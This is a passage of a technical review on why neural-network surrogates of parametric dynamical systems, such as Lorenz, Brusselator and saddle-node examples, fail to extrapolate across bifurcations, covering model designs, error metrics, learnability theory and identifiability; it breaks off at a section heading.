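# Why smooth learned models of parametric dynamics fail to extrapolate across bifurcations and regime shifts

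## Parameters, bifurcations and learned surrogates

A parametric dynamical system is a rule for how something changes over time, with a setting that selects one version of the rule. For a fluid in a pipe, the setting might be the speed of the flow; for a power grid, the electrical load; and for a food chain, the amount of prey that the habitat can feed. Simulating such a system from its equations can be slow, and often nobody has the equations. Researchers therefore train neural networks on recorded or simulated runs and use them in place of the simulator or the real system. A network used this way is called a surrogate. Some surrogates also take the setting as an input, usually so that people can run them at settings for which no recording exists.

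A small change in a parameter can qualitatively change a system's long-run behaviour. For example, a steady flow may begin to oscillate, or a population that used to rise and fall may die out. Such a change is called a bifurcation. Surrogates trained on one side of a bifurcation often predict the wrong behaviour on the other side, though some predict it correctly.

### States, vector fields and attractors

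The state x is the list of numbers that determines what the system does next, such as the population of each species in a food chain. The control parameter p stays fixed during a run. The vector field f(x, p) gives the rate of change of the state, so dx/dt = f(x, p). The flow map takes each starting state to the state the system reaches after a time t. Surrogates can approximate either the vector field or the flow map. A Neural ODE represents the vector field with a network and uses a numerical solver to integrate it. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Trede, Doll and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurrent network as an approximation of the flow map over one sampling interval.

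Most trajectories eventually settle onto an attractor. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) defines an attractor as a closed set that trajectories never leave, that draws in every state from some open region (the attractor's basin), and that contains no smaller set with the same properties. An attractor can be a fixed point, a limit cycle (a closed loop that the state follows forever) or a chaotic set, on which the motion never repeats. A system with several attractors at one value of p is multistable, and the starting state determines which attractor a trajectory reaches.

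A transient is the part of a trajectory before it settles, and it can last so long that an observer mistakes it for the settled state. When a long transient ends, the system seems to change abruptly, even though, as Cantisán, Seoane and Sanjuán (2020) point out in *Transient dynamics of the Lorenz system with a parameter drift*, nothing outside it has changed. It therefore helps to use "regime shift" for any observed abrupt move from one behaviour to another, whatever its cause, and to reserve "bifurcation" for a change in the attractors themselves.

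Motion on an attractor can be described by its invariant measure and its stability. The invariant measure is the share of time that a long trajectory spends in each part of the state space. Stability depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to the state. At a fixed point the Jacobian is constant, and a small disturbance dies away if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts and grows if any has a positive one. Along a chaotic trajectory the Jacobian keeps changing, so stability is measured by the largest Lyapunov exponent λ. This is the average growth rate (1/t) log(d(t)/d(0)) over a long time t, where d is the distance between two trajectories that start extremely close together. It is negative at a stable fixed point, zero on a limit cycle and positive in chaos.

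The inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, in which a small error grows by a factor of e. Magri, Novoa and Özalp (2026), in *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data*, compute λ of about 0.905 for the chaotic Lorenz system described below, which gives a Lyapunov time of about 1.1 time units. At that rate, an error of one part in a million grows to order one in about 15 time units, and measuring the initial state a thousand times more accurately delays this by less than eight. Two long trajectories on one attractor soon differ in their state at any given moment, but their statistics still match because they share the same invariant measure. Magri and colleagues assume a single attractor here; in a multistable system, the statistics match only within a basin.

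### Types of bifurcation

In the benchmark systems, f depends smoothly on p, so the equations do not jump at a bifurcation. Göbel and Cheng (2026) note in *Bifurcations from Weight Space* that the invariant measure reorganises instead. The following types of bifurcation recur in the literature on surrogates.

- In a saddle-node bifurcation a stable and an unstable fixed point approach each other, merge and vanish, as in dx/dt = p − x² when p falls through zero. The state then has to leave for some other attractor, possibly a distant one. Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026), in *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, name this as the mechanism behind a possible collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the current system that keeps Europe warm.
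- In a supercritical pitchfork bifurcation a fixed point loses its stability and two new stable ones branch off symmetrically. The standard example is dx/dt = px − x³, where the new points sit at plus and minus √p.
- In a supercritical Hopf bifurcation a pair of complex eigenvalues crosses the imaginary axis, and the fixed point gives way to a stable limit cycle whose size grows smoothly from zero. The Brusselator, a model of a self-catalysing chemical reaction with parameters a and b, does this at b = 1 + a².
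- A subcritical Hopf bifurcation has the same eigenvalue crossing but no small stable cycle on the far side. An unstable cycle shrinks onto the fixed point instead, and once the point is unstable trajectories jump to whatever attractor lies further off.
- At a period doubling, an orbit that repeats after a time τ gives way to one that repeats after 2τ. Doublings often come in a cascade that ends in chaos: in the Hénon map, a two-variable system in discrete time, the first five fall at a = 0.367, 0.913, 1.026, 1.051 and 1.057, and chaos begins at about 1.058.
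- In a boundary crisis a chaotic attractor touches the edge of its own basin and stops being an attractor. Trajectories still move chaotically for a time and then escape. In the three-species food chain that Zhai and colleagues study, this happens when the carrying capacity K, the amount of the bottom resource that the habitat can hold, passes about 0.99976; beyond it the predator eventually dies out.
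- Some global bifurcations leave every fixed point's stability as it was. They involve a saddle, a fixed point that attracts in some directions and repels in others. At an isolated value of p, a trajectory that leaves a saddle lands exactly on a path leading into the same saddle (a homoclinic connection) or into another one (a heteroclinic connection). The arrangement of trajectories across the whole state space changes, yet no eigenvalue changes sign, so a calculation at the fixed points gives no warning.

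### The Lorenz system

One system shows several of these at once, and most of the papers discussed here use it. Edward Lorenz proposed it as a simple model of convection in the atmosphere. Its state has three components, x, y and z:

dx/dt = σ(y − x), dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − βz.

The parameters σ and β are usually fixed at 10 and 8/3, while ρ, which represents the temperature difference driving the convection, is varied. Cantisán and colleagues describe how the dynamics change as ρ rises. Below ρ = 1, the fluid is at rest and the origin is the only attractor. At ρ = 1, a pitchfork bifurcation creates two stable fixed points at x = y = ±√(β(ρ − 1)) and z = ρ − 1, which correspond to steady rolls turning in opposite directions. At about ρ = 13.93, a homoclinic bifurcation creates a chaotic set that does not attract. Trajectories may then wander chaotically before settling on one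 of the rolls, and this wandering lasts longer as ρ increases. At about ρ = 24.06, the wandering becomes permanent and the chaotic set becomes an attractor. The two fixed points also remain stable until a subcritical Hopf bifurcation at ρ = σ(σ + β + 3)/(σ − β − 1) = 470/19 ≈ 24.74. Above that value, the chaotic set is the only attractor in the range relevant to the surrogate experiments.

Between ρ = 24.06 and 24.74, three attractors coexist. Cantisán and colleagues started 100,000 trajectories from a sphere of radius 30 at ρ = 24.5, and 79,522 went to the chaotic attractor and roughly 10,000 to each fixed point. A surrogate that produced chaos from every starting state would be right for about 80% of these trajectories but miss two of the three attractors. Papers give both 24.06 and 24.74 as "the transition to chaos", and Trede and colleagues use each figure in a different place. The two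 values mark different changes in the dynamics, and an eigenvalue calculation finds only the higher one.

A slowly drifting parameter also makes the critical value harder to identify from data. Cantisán and colleagues lowered ρ from 24.5 by 0.001 per time unit, and in the run they show, the chaotic motion persisted until ρ reached 23.3. That is about 0.75 below the value at which the chaotic attractor disappears when ρ is held constant, so reading the critical value off that run would give an error of that size. Benchmark simulations mostly avoid this error by keeping p constant in each run, but this is often impossible when measuring natural systems.

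### Ways of supplying the parameter

The simplest way to make a surrogate depend on p is to append p to the state the network takes as input, so that one set of weights is used for every parameter value. Vlachas, Vlachas and Chatzi (2025), in *Beyond Static Models*, call this approach state augmentation.

Vlachas and colleagues prefer a hypernetwork, PHLieNet, a second network that takes in p and outputs the weights of the forecasting network. They argue that a parameter fed in as an extra input can shift the operating point of the network's units but cannot alter the matrices that carry the state forward, which govern properties such as growth rates. This argument holds exactly for a linear network but is too strong for one with curved activation functions, because moving a unit along its curve changes its slope, which enters the Jacobian. The extra input can therefore also change the dynamics,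 though less directly than the hypernetwork does.

A third design, intermediate between the two, makes every weight a sum θ = θ_c + l·θ_v, where θ_c and θ_v are shared across all parameter values and l is a short list of numbers, the latent features, specific to each value. l can be learned from the trajectories alone, so training does not require knowing p. Several groups have found that the learned features closely track the true control parameter. Predicting the dynamics at a new parameter value still requires a value of l, which Trede and colleagues obtain by fitting a simple curve of l against p over the training range and extrapolating it.

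Reservoir computers use p in yet another way. A reservoir computer is a recurrent network whose internal weights are random and never change. Rao, Zhai and Lai (2026), in *RC Prediction*, give the update of its internal state r as

r(next) = (1 − α) r + α tanh[W r + V u + k w (p + b)],

where u is the observed state of the system, W, V and w are fixed random weights, α sets how quickly r responds, and k and b scale and shift the parameter so that it is comparable in size to the other inputs. Only a linear map from r (with half of its entries squared) to the next value of u needs fitting. A single regression does this for the data from all training values of p together. Formally it is state augmentation again, with random weights where the other design has trained ones.

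### Trained on one step, run for thousands

Whichever design they choose, researchers usually train it for short-range accuracy. Göbel and Cheng, for instance, minimise the squared difference between the network's output and the true increment (x(t + Δt) − x(t))/Δt, summed over all trajectories and parameter values. During training, the network receives the true state at every step. In use, the true state is unavailable, so the user supplies a short warm-up and then feeds each prediction back as the next input. This procedure, called closed-loop rollout, carries every small error into the next step's input.

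A network can predict one step ahead well, as it was trained to do, and still do badly in closed loop, where it runs on its own output. Closed-loop errors push the state off the attractor into regions with little or no training data, and the surrogate has to bring it back. Adding noise to the training inputs helps because, as Magri and colleagues explain, the network then trains on a neighbourhood of the attractor as well as the attractor itself. Göbel and Cheng use noise of 5 per cent of the typical variation in the data. Zhai and colleagues regard one-step accuracy as insufficient evidence that a model has learned a chaotic system, and accept a model only if its rollouts follow several cycles of oscillation at the training parameters. This check is sensible, but it tests the model only at values of p that have data.

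### Three meanings of "outside the training range"

The terms "extrapolation", "generalisation", "unseen parameters" and even "interpolation" can refer to different tests in different papers. Göbel and Cheng test interpolation on parameter values that lie inside the training range but were withheld from training. Vlachas and colleagues test it on parameter values from the training set, so only the trajectories are new.

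For values that really are new, it pays to separate three situations.

A surrogate needs only a modest adjustment to handle a new parameter value within a known regime. Göbel and Cheng train on the Lorenz system with ρ from 10 to 35 and test on values that include the range from 5 to 9. The attractors in that range are the same pair of fixed points that the training data contained at ρ = 10, somewhat displaced, so the surrogate has to move each fixed point to the right place and keep it stable.

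Trede and colleagues test whether a surrogate can predict the dynamics beyond a bifurcation. They train on 16 values of ρ between 5 and 22.5, where every trajectory ends at a fixed point, and test up to 35, where none does. They call success at this task topological generalisation. Two systems are topologically equivalent if a continuous, reversible deformation of the state space maps the trajectories of one onto those of the other and preserves the direction of time. No such deformation connects the systems on the two sides of a bifurcation, so the surrogate has to produce a kind of behaviour absent from its training data.

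An attractor can also grow or become more intricate while the regime stays the same kind. In Göbel and Cheng's test at ρ between 36 and 40, the motion is chaotic, as it was in training for ρ above about 24, but the points around which it circulates rise from z = 34 at the edge of the training range to z = 39. For the Brusselator, they train on b from 1.5 to 4 and test up to 4.8, and the growing limit cycles eventually leave the region of state space that the training data covered. The network may fail in these tests solely because it has no data on the states at which it is evaluated.

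Göbel and Cheng's training ranges for both systems straddle the Hopf point, so scores on those outer intervals, good or bad, are not evidence about extrapolating across a bifurcation. Several apparent contradictions in the literature come from comparing results across these three tasks.

### Measures of error and their blind spots

The basic measure is the normalised root-mean-square error, the distance between predicted and true state at time t divided by the standard deviation of the true data. In a chaotic system it is nearly useless at long times because even a perfect surrogate started with a rounding error will end up far from the true trajectory, as Göring and colleagues point out. The average squared error also does not measure long-run statistics and may not reveal that a whole attractor is missing. Near a fixed point, the normalisation makes the measure too sensitive. When Göbel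 and Cheng tested the Brusselator at b between 1.1 and 1.4, the true state hardly moved after its transient, so the standard deviation was close to zero and tiny offsets counted as failures. They decline to interpret the resulting difference between two methods.

Time-to-threshold is how long the normalised error stays below a set level, commonly 0.2. It is a single readable number, but chaos limits how large it can get. In the Lorenz test at ρ from 36 to 40, all four methods that Göbel and Cheng compared crossed the threshold after about two to three Lyapunov times. A surrogate that goes on to trace the correct attractor can get the same score as one that diverges to infinity just after crossing. To detect such divergence, they also report the share of rollouts that stay within 1.5 times the extent of the true trajectories, though a surrogate could stay in bounds by settling on a spurious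 fixed point. When a range of p includes both fixed points and chaos, an average over it mostly reflects how much of each it contains.

Other measures compare long-run behaviour and ignore the timing of individual trajectories. The power-spectrum error of Vlachas and colleagues is the average absolute difference, in decibels, between the strength of each frequency in the predicted and true signals. Chaotic divergence has little effect on it. However, it discards phase and treats each coordinate separately, so two attractors of different shape can have the same spectra. It also ignores sign, so a Lorenz surrogate that settles on the wrong fixed point, with the signs of x and y reversed, gets a perfect score.

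The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that the points of one must move to turn it into the other. It remains meaningful when one attractor is a single point and the other a chaotic set, so it suits comparisons across a bifurcation. Göring and colleagues apply it to the time spent in each part of the state space, sum over starting states, and prove that missing one attractor then produces an error proportional to the volume of its basin. Trede and colleagues use a version that takes less computation because it compares only the local maxima and minima of one coordinate. Both versions ignore the order of events, so a surrogate that travelled the right attractor at half speed would have a distance of zero. Göring and colleagues' second test would detect this error, because it requires the Lyapunov exponents to agree in sign and the largest to be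 close in value. Run length also matters, because a chaotic transient that outlasts the run looks like a chaotic attractor.

For systems that can collapse, Zhai and colleagues use the collapse prediction rate, the fraction of independent trials at p beyond the critical value in which the predicted state falls below a threshold and stays there. A trial without a collapse is weak evidence against the surrogate, because transients grow very long close to the critical value and the rollout may end before the collapse. Rao and colleagues therefore report the rollout length with every result. They also count numerical blow-up of the surrogate separately from physical collapse, and they do not expect the predicted state after a collapse to be correct, because the training data include no post-collapse states. Most importantly, the rate is measured only beyond the critical value, so a surrogate that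 collapsed at every setting would score 100 per cent. The rate therefore means little without matching rollouts at values of p where the real system survives.

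## Theory: why a smooth map from parameters to weights is not guaranteed at a bifurcation

Every design for making a surrogate depend on p uses a smooth function of p. In a hypernetwork such as PHLieNet, this function maps p to the forecasting network's weights. The mapping can work only if good weights for neighbouring parameter values lie on a continuous path. Vlachas and colleagues give conditions under which such a path exists, including that no bifurcation occurs.

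### The learnability proposition

Let f^w be the vector field that the forecasting network represents when its weights are w. For each p, Vlachas and colleagues define the loss

L(w, p) = E ‖f^w(x) − f(x, p)‖², with x drawn from μ_p.

This is the squared error in the rate of change, averaged over the distribution μ_p of states the system visits at p, such as the invariant measure of its attractor. They let p vary over a closed and bounded range and make four assumptions.

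- The field f is infinitely differentiable in x and p together, no bifurcation occurs in the range, and the attractor and μ_p vary smoothly with p.
- For every p the loss has a local minimum w*(p), and the network is flexible enough for some such minimum to have a loss as small as one likes.
- At that minimum the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the weights, is positive definite. This is meant to hold after allowing for symmetries, such as swapping two units in a layer, that alter w but not the function it computes.
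- The hypernetwork can approximate any continuous function from parameters to weights.

Under these assumptions, for every ε > 0 there is a hypernetwork whose loss stays below ε at every p in the range.

The proof, which Vlachas and colleagues give as a sketch, starts from the good weights that the second assumption supplies at each p separately, and then has to join them up. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇_w L(w, p) = 0. The implicit function theorem concerns equations of this form. If the left side is smooth and its matrix of derivatives with respect to w is invertible at one solution, then the solution continues as a smooth function of p nearby. Here that matrix is H, which is invertible because it is positive definite, and differentiating the equation gives the speed at which the weights move:

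dw*/dp = −H⁻¹ ∂(∇_w L)/∂p.

Vlachas and colleagues join these local solutions into a continuous choice of weights over the whole range. By the fourth assumption, a hypernetwork can approximate that choice. Because the loss is continuous in w, small errors in the weights raise the loss only slightly.

According to the proposition, a suitable hypernetwork exists, but training on a finite set of parameter values is not guaranteed to find it. The argument also covers only values of p inside the range, so it does not support parameter extrapolation, even far from any bifurcation.

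Vlachas and colleagues note that at a bifurcation, minima of the loss can merge, split or disappear, H can become singular, and the path of weights can break. They suggest sampling p more densely near the bifurcation and giving PHLieNet more anchors, the reference values of p between which it interpolates. Both remedies require the training range to contain the bifurcation. As evidence of the limitation at bifurcations, they cite the failure of every model they tested on the Lorenz system at ρ from 36 to 40, but that range lies entirely within the chaotic regime.

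The condition on H can also fail far from any bifurcation. Suppose the attractor is a fixed point x* and the training data exclude transients, as in PHLieNet's experiments. Then every data point is x*, where f is zero, and the loss reduces to ‖f^w(x*)‖². Where the loss is zero, H has rank at most the number of state components, which is three for the Lorenz system. A network with ten thousand weights therefore has thousands of directions in which the loss is flat, far more than the symmetries account for. Even a network that outputs zero everywhere would fit such data perfectly. Many other choices of weights would too, and a smooth path through them may well exist, but the implicit function theorem does not guarantee one.

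### A smooth field and an abrupt attractor

At a bifurcation, the attractor changes abruptly, and μ_p with it, even though f changes continuously. Because μ_p determines where the loss measures errors, the best weights can jump too.

For example, in the one-variable system dx/dt = p + x − x³, raising p by 0.001 raises the right-hand side by 0.001 at every x. For p between about −0.385 and 0.385, there are two stable fixed points, and a system resting at the lower one follows it as p is raised over successive runs. At p = 2/(3√3) ≈ 0.385, the lower point reaches x ≈ −0.577 and vanishes in a saddle-node bifurcation. The state then moves to the upper point, at x ≈ 1.155.

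Suppose we fit a straight line to f, using data scattered closely around the attractor. The best slope is roughly the derivative 1 − 3x² at the attractor, which is about 0 just below the critical parameter value and about −3 just above it. The slope jumps because the data move to a different part of the field, even though the field itself hardly changes.

Suppose instead that the data covered the whole relevant state space in the same way at every p, for example uniformly from x = −2 to x = 2. The best line then has intercept p and slope −1.4 at every p, so the weights vary smoothly through the bifurcation. For any model, if the distribution of x does not depend on p, then p enters the loss only through f, and the implicit function theorem applies at the critical value too, provided that H is invertible. Full coverage therefore removes this obstacle, but it is practical for only two or three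 state variables and quickly becomes impractical for more.

However, smooth weights do not guarantee the right attractor. The line just fitted has a single stable fixed point at x = p/1.4 for every p, so it has no bifurcation. A cubic model with coefficients p, 1, 0 and −1 reproduces the bifurcation exactly, and only the first coefficient depends on p. A real network falls between the line and the cubic, with some remaining error in the vector field that has its own effects near a bifurcation.

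Experiments suggest that weights often jump at a bifurcation but don't have to. Göbel and Cheng fine-tuned a separate copy of one network at each parameter value and fitted a smooth map through the resulting weights. In the Lorenz system, those weights changed fastest at ρ = 24.51 ± 0.23, inside the window where chaos and two stable fixed points coexist. They started every copy from the same network because independently trained networks can differ by a symmetry, such as a reordering of units, and those differences would have hidden the effect of ρ. The weights that PHLieNet generated showed no discernible sign of the bifurcation. PHLieNet is trained only to forecast accurately, and many sets of weights can give nearly the same forecasts, so its weights can vary smoothly through the critical value.

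### Chaotic attractors that vary roughly with the parameter

The first assumption also requires μ_p to vary smoothly where no bifurcation occurs. This is a safe assumption for a stable fixed point but a substantial one for chaos, and a branch of mathematics studies when it holds. Baladi (2014), in *Linear Response, Or Else*, defines linear response to mean that μ_p is differentiable in the parameter and that its derivative can be computed from the unperturbed system and how fast the dynamics change with the parameter.

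Ruelle proved linear response for Anosov systems, in which every direction of the state space stretches or contracts at a uniform rate, apart from the direction of motion in continuous time. The logistic map x → px(1 − x) behaves differently, although it is a polynomial in both x and p. *Whitney-Holder continuity of the SRB measure for transversal families* (2013) describes a result of Thunberg on this map. Arbitrarily close to certain chaotic values of p, there are values at which the attractor is a periodic orbit. Along some sequences of these values, the invariant measure converges to one concentrated on an unstable periodic orbit instead of the chaotic measure at the limit, so the invariant measure is discontinuous in p there. In families of this type, the parameter values with the best-understood form of chaos have positive total length but contain no interval, so the chaotic, bifurcation-free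 range of p that the proposition needs is not available.

Other failures of smoothness are milder. *Linear response formula for piecewise expanding unimodal maps* (2007) concerns one-humped maps of an interval that stretch everywhere except at a corner. Long-run averages in these families need not change in proportion to the parameter. *On linear response for discontinuous perturbations of smooth endomorphisms* (2024) reports that, for a related class of expanding maps, a parameter change of t moves the invariant measure by an amount of order t|ln t| at worst. For t = 0.001 that is about seven times as large as a proportional change, which would hardly affect a surrogate. The practical effect of roughness thus depends on the system. The Lorenz system near ρ = 28 seems to be a benign case, since numerical work cited in *Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems* (Louw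 and Ortega, 2025) found linear response there.

### How a small error moves a fixed point

Even with data everywhere and smoothly varying weights, the learned field differs a little from the true one. The effect on a fixed point x*(p) follows from its defining equation f(x*(p), p) = 0. Differentiating with respect to p gives J dx*/dp + ∂f/∂p = 0, where J is the Jacobian at the fixed point, and so

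dx*/dp = −J⁻¹ ∂f/∂p.

An error in the learned field shifts the fixed point in the same way as a change in p. If the learned field is f + e, where e is small, its fixed point lies at approximately x* − J⁻¹e. Along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ, the displacement is the error in that direction divided by −λ. An error of 0.01 moves the point by 0.01 if λ = −1 and by 0.1 if λ = −0.1. The same error moves the point further as λ approaches zero, and the formula is undefined at λ = 0.

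The standard saddle-node system dx/dt = p − x² has a stable fixed point at √p, where J = −2√p. Suppose a surrogate learns dx/dt = p − 0.01 − x², which is 0.01 too low everywhere. Its squared error in the rate of change is 0.0001 at every x and p, so it would get the same score for one-step accuracy throughout.

At p = 1 the surrogate's stable point is at 0.995 instead of 1, an error of about 0.005. At p = 0.02 it is at 0.1 instead of 0.141, an error of about 0.04. The formula gives a slightly smaller error, 0.035, because J changes between the two points. At p = 0.005 the true system has a stable point at 0.071, but the surrogate's rate of change is negative everywhere, so it has no fixed point and x goes to minus infinity.

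Started at the true fixed point for p = 0.005, the surrogate's state runs away slowly at first. It drifts only from 0.071 to 0.006 in the first 10 time units and diverges after about 33, so a short rollout would not show the failure. If the error had the opposite sign, the surrogate would keep a stable point for p between −0.01 and 0, where the true state has already run away, and so would fail to predict a real collapse.

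In this example the critical value shifts by exactly the size of the error, from 0 to 0.01. A pitchfork is far more sensitive. Add 0.01 to dx/dt = px − x³, and the symmetric branching at p = 0 disappears. One stable point moves continuously to positive x as p increases, and the second appears only at p = 3(0.005)^(2/3) ≈ 0.088. Between 0 and 0.088 the surrogate has one stable state where the true system has two. The pitchfork of the Lorenz system at ρ = 1 depends on the system's symmetry under reversing the signs of x and y, so a network that respects this symmetry only approximately can make the same kind of error.

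Near a Hopf bifurcation, a surrogate needs accurate derivatives of the field as well as accurate values, because the derivatives determine whether the fixed point is stable. In the Brusselator, the Jacobian J has determinant a², which stays away from zero, so a small error in the field moves the fixed point only slightly. Its stability depends on the trace of J, which is b − 1 − a². At a = 1 and b = 1.98, the trace is −0.02 and the fixed point is stable. If the surrogate's trace is too high by 0.03, its fixed point is unstable and it oscillates where the true system comes to rest. This can happen even when the surrogate's field values are accurate, because a small error can have a steep slope. For example, 0.001 sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.001, but its derivative reaches 1.

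### Structural stability

Two functions are C¹-close if their values and first derivatives are close at every point. A system is structurally stable if every system sufficiently C¹-close to it is topologically equivalent to it. For discrete-time maps, Louw and Ortega use the version of equivalence in which the deformation matches the two systems step by step. If the deformation can also be made as small as one likes by reducing the error, they call the system strongly structurally stable.

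A surrogate of a structurally stable system reproduces its qualitative behaviour once the surrogate's error is small enough, and how small depends on p. In the saddle-node example, a uniform error leaves the qualitative behaviour unchanged if it is smaller than p, so the tolerance is 1 at p = 1, 0.005 at p = 0.005 and zero at p = 0. At a bifurcation the system is not structurally stable, because arbitrarily small changes in the field can lead to either regime. No finite training accuracy is therefore sufficient all the way up to the critical value, although better training can narrow the band of p in which the surrogate is in the wrong regime.

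Many systems of interest are not structurally stable, even far from a visible change of regime. For smooth invertible maps on a compact space, structural stability is equivalent to uniform stretching and contraction on the recurrent part of the dynamics, together with suitably transverse crossings between the sets of states that approach it and leave it. The Lorenz system at ρ = 28 is not structurally stable because its attractor contains the fixed point at the origin. Tucker proved in 1999 that the attractor nevertheless survives small changes of parameter. Its detailed arrangement of trajectories can change under small perturbations while the motion remains chaotic and looks much the same. Structural stability is therefore sufficient for a surrogate to succeed, but often not necessary.

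### From accurate steps to accurate statistics

For chaotic systems, the useful target is the invariant measure, and low one-step error does not guarantee that a model reproduces it. Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, trained Neural ODEs on 10,000 points from the Lorenz system at ρ = 28. One network had an average relative error below 5 per cent in the vector field on 8,000 test points, but its long trajectories did not trace the Lorenz attractor. They then trained similar networks with the squared error in the Jacobian added to the loss. The table compares the two losses for a plain feedforward network, a residual network and a Fourier neural operator, which processes frequency components. The Wasserstein distances come from runs of 500 time units.

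| Network | Wasserstein distance, one-step loss | Wasserstein distance, Jacobian added | Error in Lyapunov exponents, one-step loss | Error in Lyapunov exponents, Jacobian added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 18.97 | 0.68 | 9.70 | 0.012 |
| Residual | 1.36 | 0.14 | 10.85 | 0.011 |
| Fourier operator | 10.54 | 1.31 | 22.16 | 0.051 |

When trained on the one-step loss alone, the networks roughly matched the positive exponent of about 0.9, which measures how fast trajectories separate. They were far off on the strongly negative exponent of about −14.5, which measures how fast trajectories return to the attractor. Even without Jacobian data, the residual network came close to the right distribution, closer than the feedforward network by a factor of fourteen. The choice of network therefore matters too, and a model with a poor Jacobian can still reproduce the statistics reasonably well.

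Park and colleagues explain the improvement with a theorem in which two conditions together imply that the surrogate's long-run distribution is close to the true one. First, the surrogate must be close to the true map, in value and in Jacobian, at every state along the surrogate's own trajectories. This is stronger than accuracy on the training data, because those trajectories may leave the data. For uniformly stretching and contracting systems, the first condition implies shadowing, which means that some true trajectory stays close to the surrogate's trajectory at every step. Second, this shadowing trajectory must be typical, meaning that its long-run averages are those of the invariant measure.

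The second condition can fail, as *On the probability of finding a nonphysical solution through shadowing* (Chandramoorthy and Wang, 2020) had already shown. The paper uses the tent map on the interval from 0 to 2, which sends x to 2x below 1 and to 4 − 2x above. From almost every starting value, the orbit spends half its time below 1. But if the starting value's binary digits each repeat the previous digit with probability 0.9, the orbit spends 90 per cent of its time below 1. There are infinitely many such values, but a randomly drawn value has probability zero of being one. Chandramoorthy and Wang construct slightly altered tent maps whose typical orbits stay close to these exceptional orbits of the original map. The altered maps are therefore nearly correct at every step but give the wrong long-run averages. Park and colleagues confirmed this for surrogates. On one such map, training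 with the Jacobian gave accurate derivatives but inaccurate statistics and Lyapunov exponents.

Louw and Ortega reach a positive result by assuming structural stability. They follow a distribution of starting states forward in time and assume that the true system is mixing, so any smooth starting distribution converges to the invariant measure. If the surrogate is C¹-close to a strongly structurally stable system, the distance between the predicted and true distributions approaches a limit that shrinks to zero as the surrogate improves. Individual forecasts still fail, and without assumptions such as mixing, the error bound they can prove for distributions also grows exponentially.

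Louw and Ortega tested this on the Lorenz system, which does not meet the assumption. They trained a reservoir computer with 1,000 units by ordinary regression on one-step predictions. When they ran forecasts from 1,000 states on one lobe of the attractor, the error in the distribution levelled off after about 9 Lyapunov times, at roughly a thirtieth of the initial distance between the two lobes. After 18 Lyapunov times, individual forecasts were no closer to the true states than unrelated states would be. So a surrogate trained without Jacobians reproduced the statistics of the same system on which the feedforward network of Park and colleagues failed. But Louw and Ortega also used a recurrent network, a penalty on large weights and 200,000 training points, twenty times as many as Park and colleagues, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences. Louw and Ortega suggest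 that training for C¹ accuracy might work better.

The obvious way to do so requires the true Jacobian, which is available from a simulator but seldom from measurements, and which takes a lot of computation to obtain in high dimensions. *Watch your neighbors* (Ko, 2026) covers the attractor with small patches and trains the surrogate to spread each patch over the next states as the true dynamics do. This made the surrogate's Jacobian considerably more accurate, and its long-run statistics remained competitive with those from methods designed to match such statistics.

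Surrogates that work from a history of measurements, or from the internal state of a reservoir, face a further difficulty because they run in a space with more dimensions than the original system, and the data fill only a thin set within it (Berry and Das, 2024, *Limits of Learning Dynamical Systems*). The reconstructed system has all the Lyapunov exponents of the original and some additional ones, whose values depend on how the fitted function continues away from the data. Berry and Das define the stability gap as the amount by which the largest exponent must exceed the original one, even with the best smooth continuation. For a history of Q measurements taken Δt apart, and under a regularity condition, they bound the gap by ln(2 + 2/Q + CQΔt), where C depends on the system. This bound is always more than ln 2, so it allows errors to double at every step relative to the original growth.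 A fit that is perfect on the attractor can therefore still be unstable around it, and Berry and Das know of no learning method that reliably makes the gap small.

The theory is more favourable for systems with random noise. Zhang, Harlim and Li (2021), in *Error Bounds of the Invariant Statistics in Machine Learning*, study systems in which noise makes the influence of the starting state decay exponentially. They prove that the error in the invariant statistics is then proportional to the error in the learned equations. A small average squared error is again insufficient, because the learned functions must also have bounded slopes and grow no faster than linearly. These conditions constrain the functions where data are scarce.

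Noise can even make the invariant measure vary smoothly through a bifurcation. If noise of strength σ acts on dx/dt = px − x³, the long-run density is proportional to exp((px² − x⁴/2)/σ²), a smooth function of p that changes gradually from one peak to two. How much this helps depends on how quickly the influence of the starting state decays. The bound that Zhang and colleagues start from multiplies the one-step error by a factor proportional to 1/(1 − r), where r < 1 is the fraction of that influence that remains after each step. With p = 1 and σ = 0.3, the state takes on the order of a thousand time units to switch between the peaks, and with σ = 0.2 about a million. In the second case r is so close to 1 that the bound is nearly useless, and any recording of realistic length would contain only one of the two peaks.

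## Theory: what data from one regime can reveal about another

The failures described so far come from small errors in the fit. A surrogate can also fail after a perfect fit, because two vector fields can agree at every state and parameter value in the training data and differ elsewhere. Whether their difference, which is zero on the data, must be zero everywhere depends on where the data lie and which functions the modeller allows. *When is a System Discoverable from Data?* (Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues, 2025) gives a criterion for sets of allowed functions that are closed under addition and subtraction. The data identify the field if and only if zero is the only allowed function that vanishes on all the data.

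### A pitchfork seen from one side

Suppose a modeller knows that a system has the pitchfork form with an extra coefficient, dx/dt = px − ax³, and knows the value of p in each run but not a. For negative p the origin is stable. If the modeller discards the transients, every recorded state is x = 0, where the term ax³ is zero for any a. The data then don't constrain a, however many runs and negative values of p they include.

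Models with a = 1, a = 0.25 and a negative a all fit the training data perfectly, but their predictions differ once p is positive. At p = 0.25, the stable states lie at ±√(0.25/a), which is ±0.5 if a = 1 and ±1.0 if a = 0.25. If a is negative, there is no stable state, and trajectories escape to infinity.

One transient that starts at x = 1 is enough to determine a. The rate of change there is p − a, so at p = −1 it is −2 if a = 1, −1.25 if a = 0.25 and −0.75 if a = −0.25. A transient that starts much closer to the origin is far less useful, because an error of δ in the measured rate at state x causes an error of δ/x³ in a. With δ = 0.01, the error in a is 0.01 at x = 1 and 10 at x = 0.1.

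Steady states beyond the bifurcation are also incomplete evidence. Suppose a modeller fits both coefficients of dx/dt = bx − ax³ using only the steady states ±0.5. There, x³ equals 0.25x, so the data determine only the ratio b/a. A model with b = 1 and a = 4 has the same steady states as one with b = 0.25 and a = 1, but returns to them four times as fast.

### The dependence on the parameter

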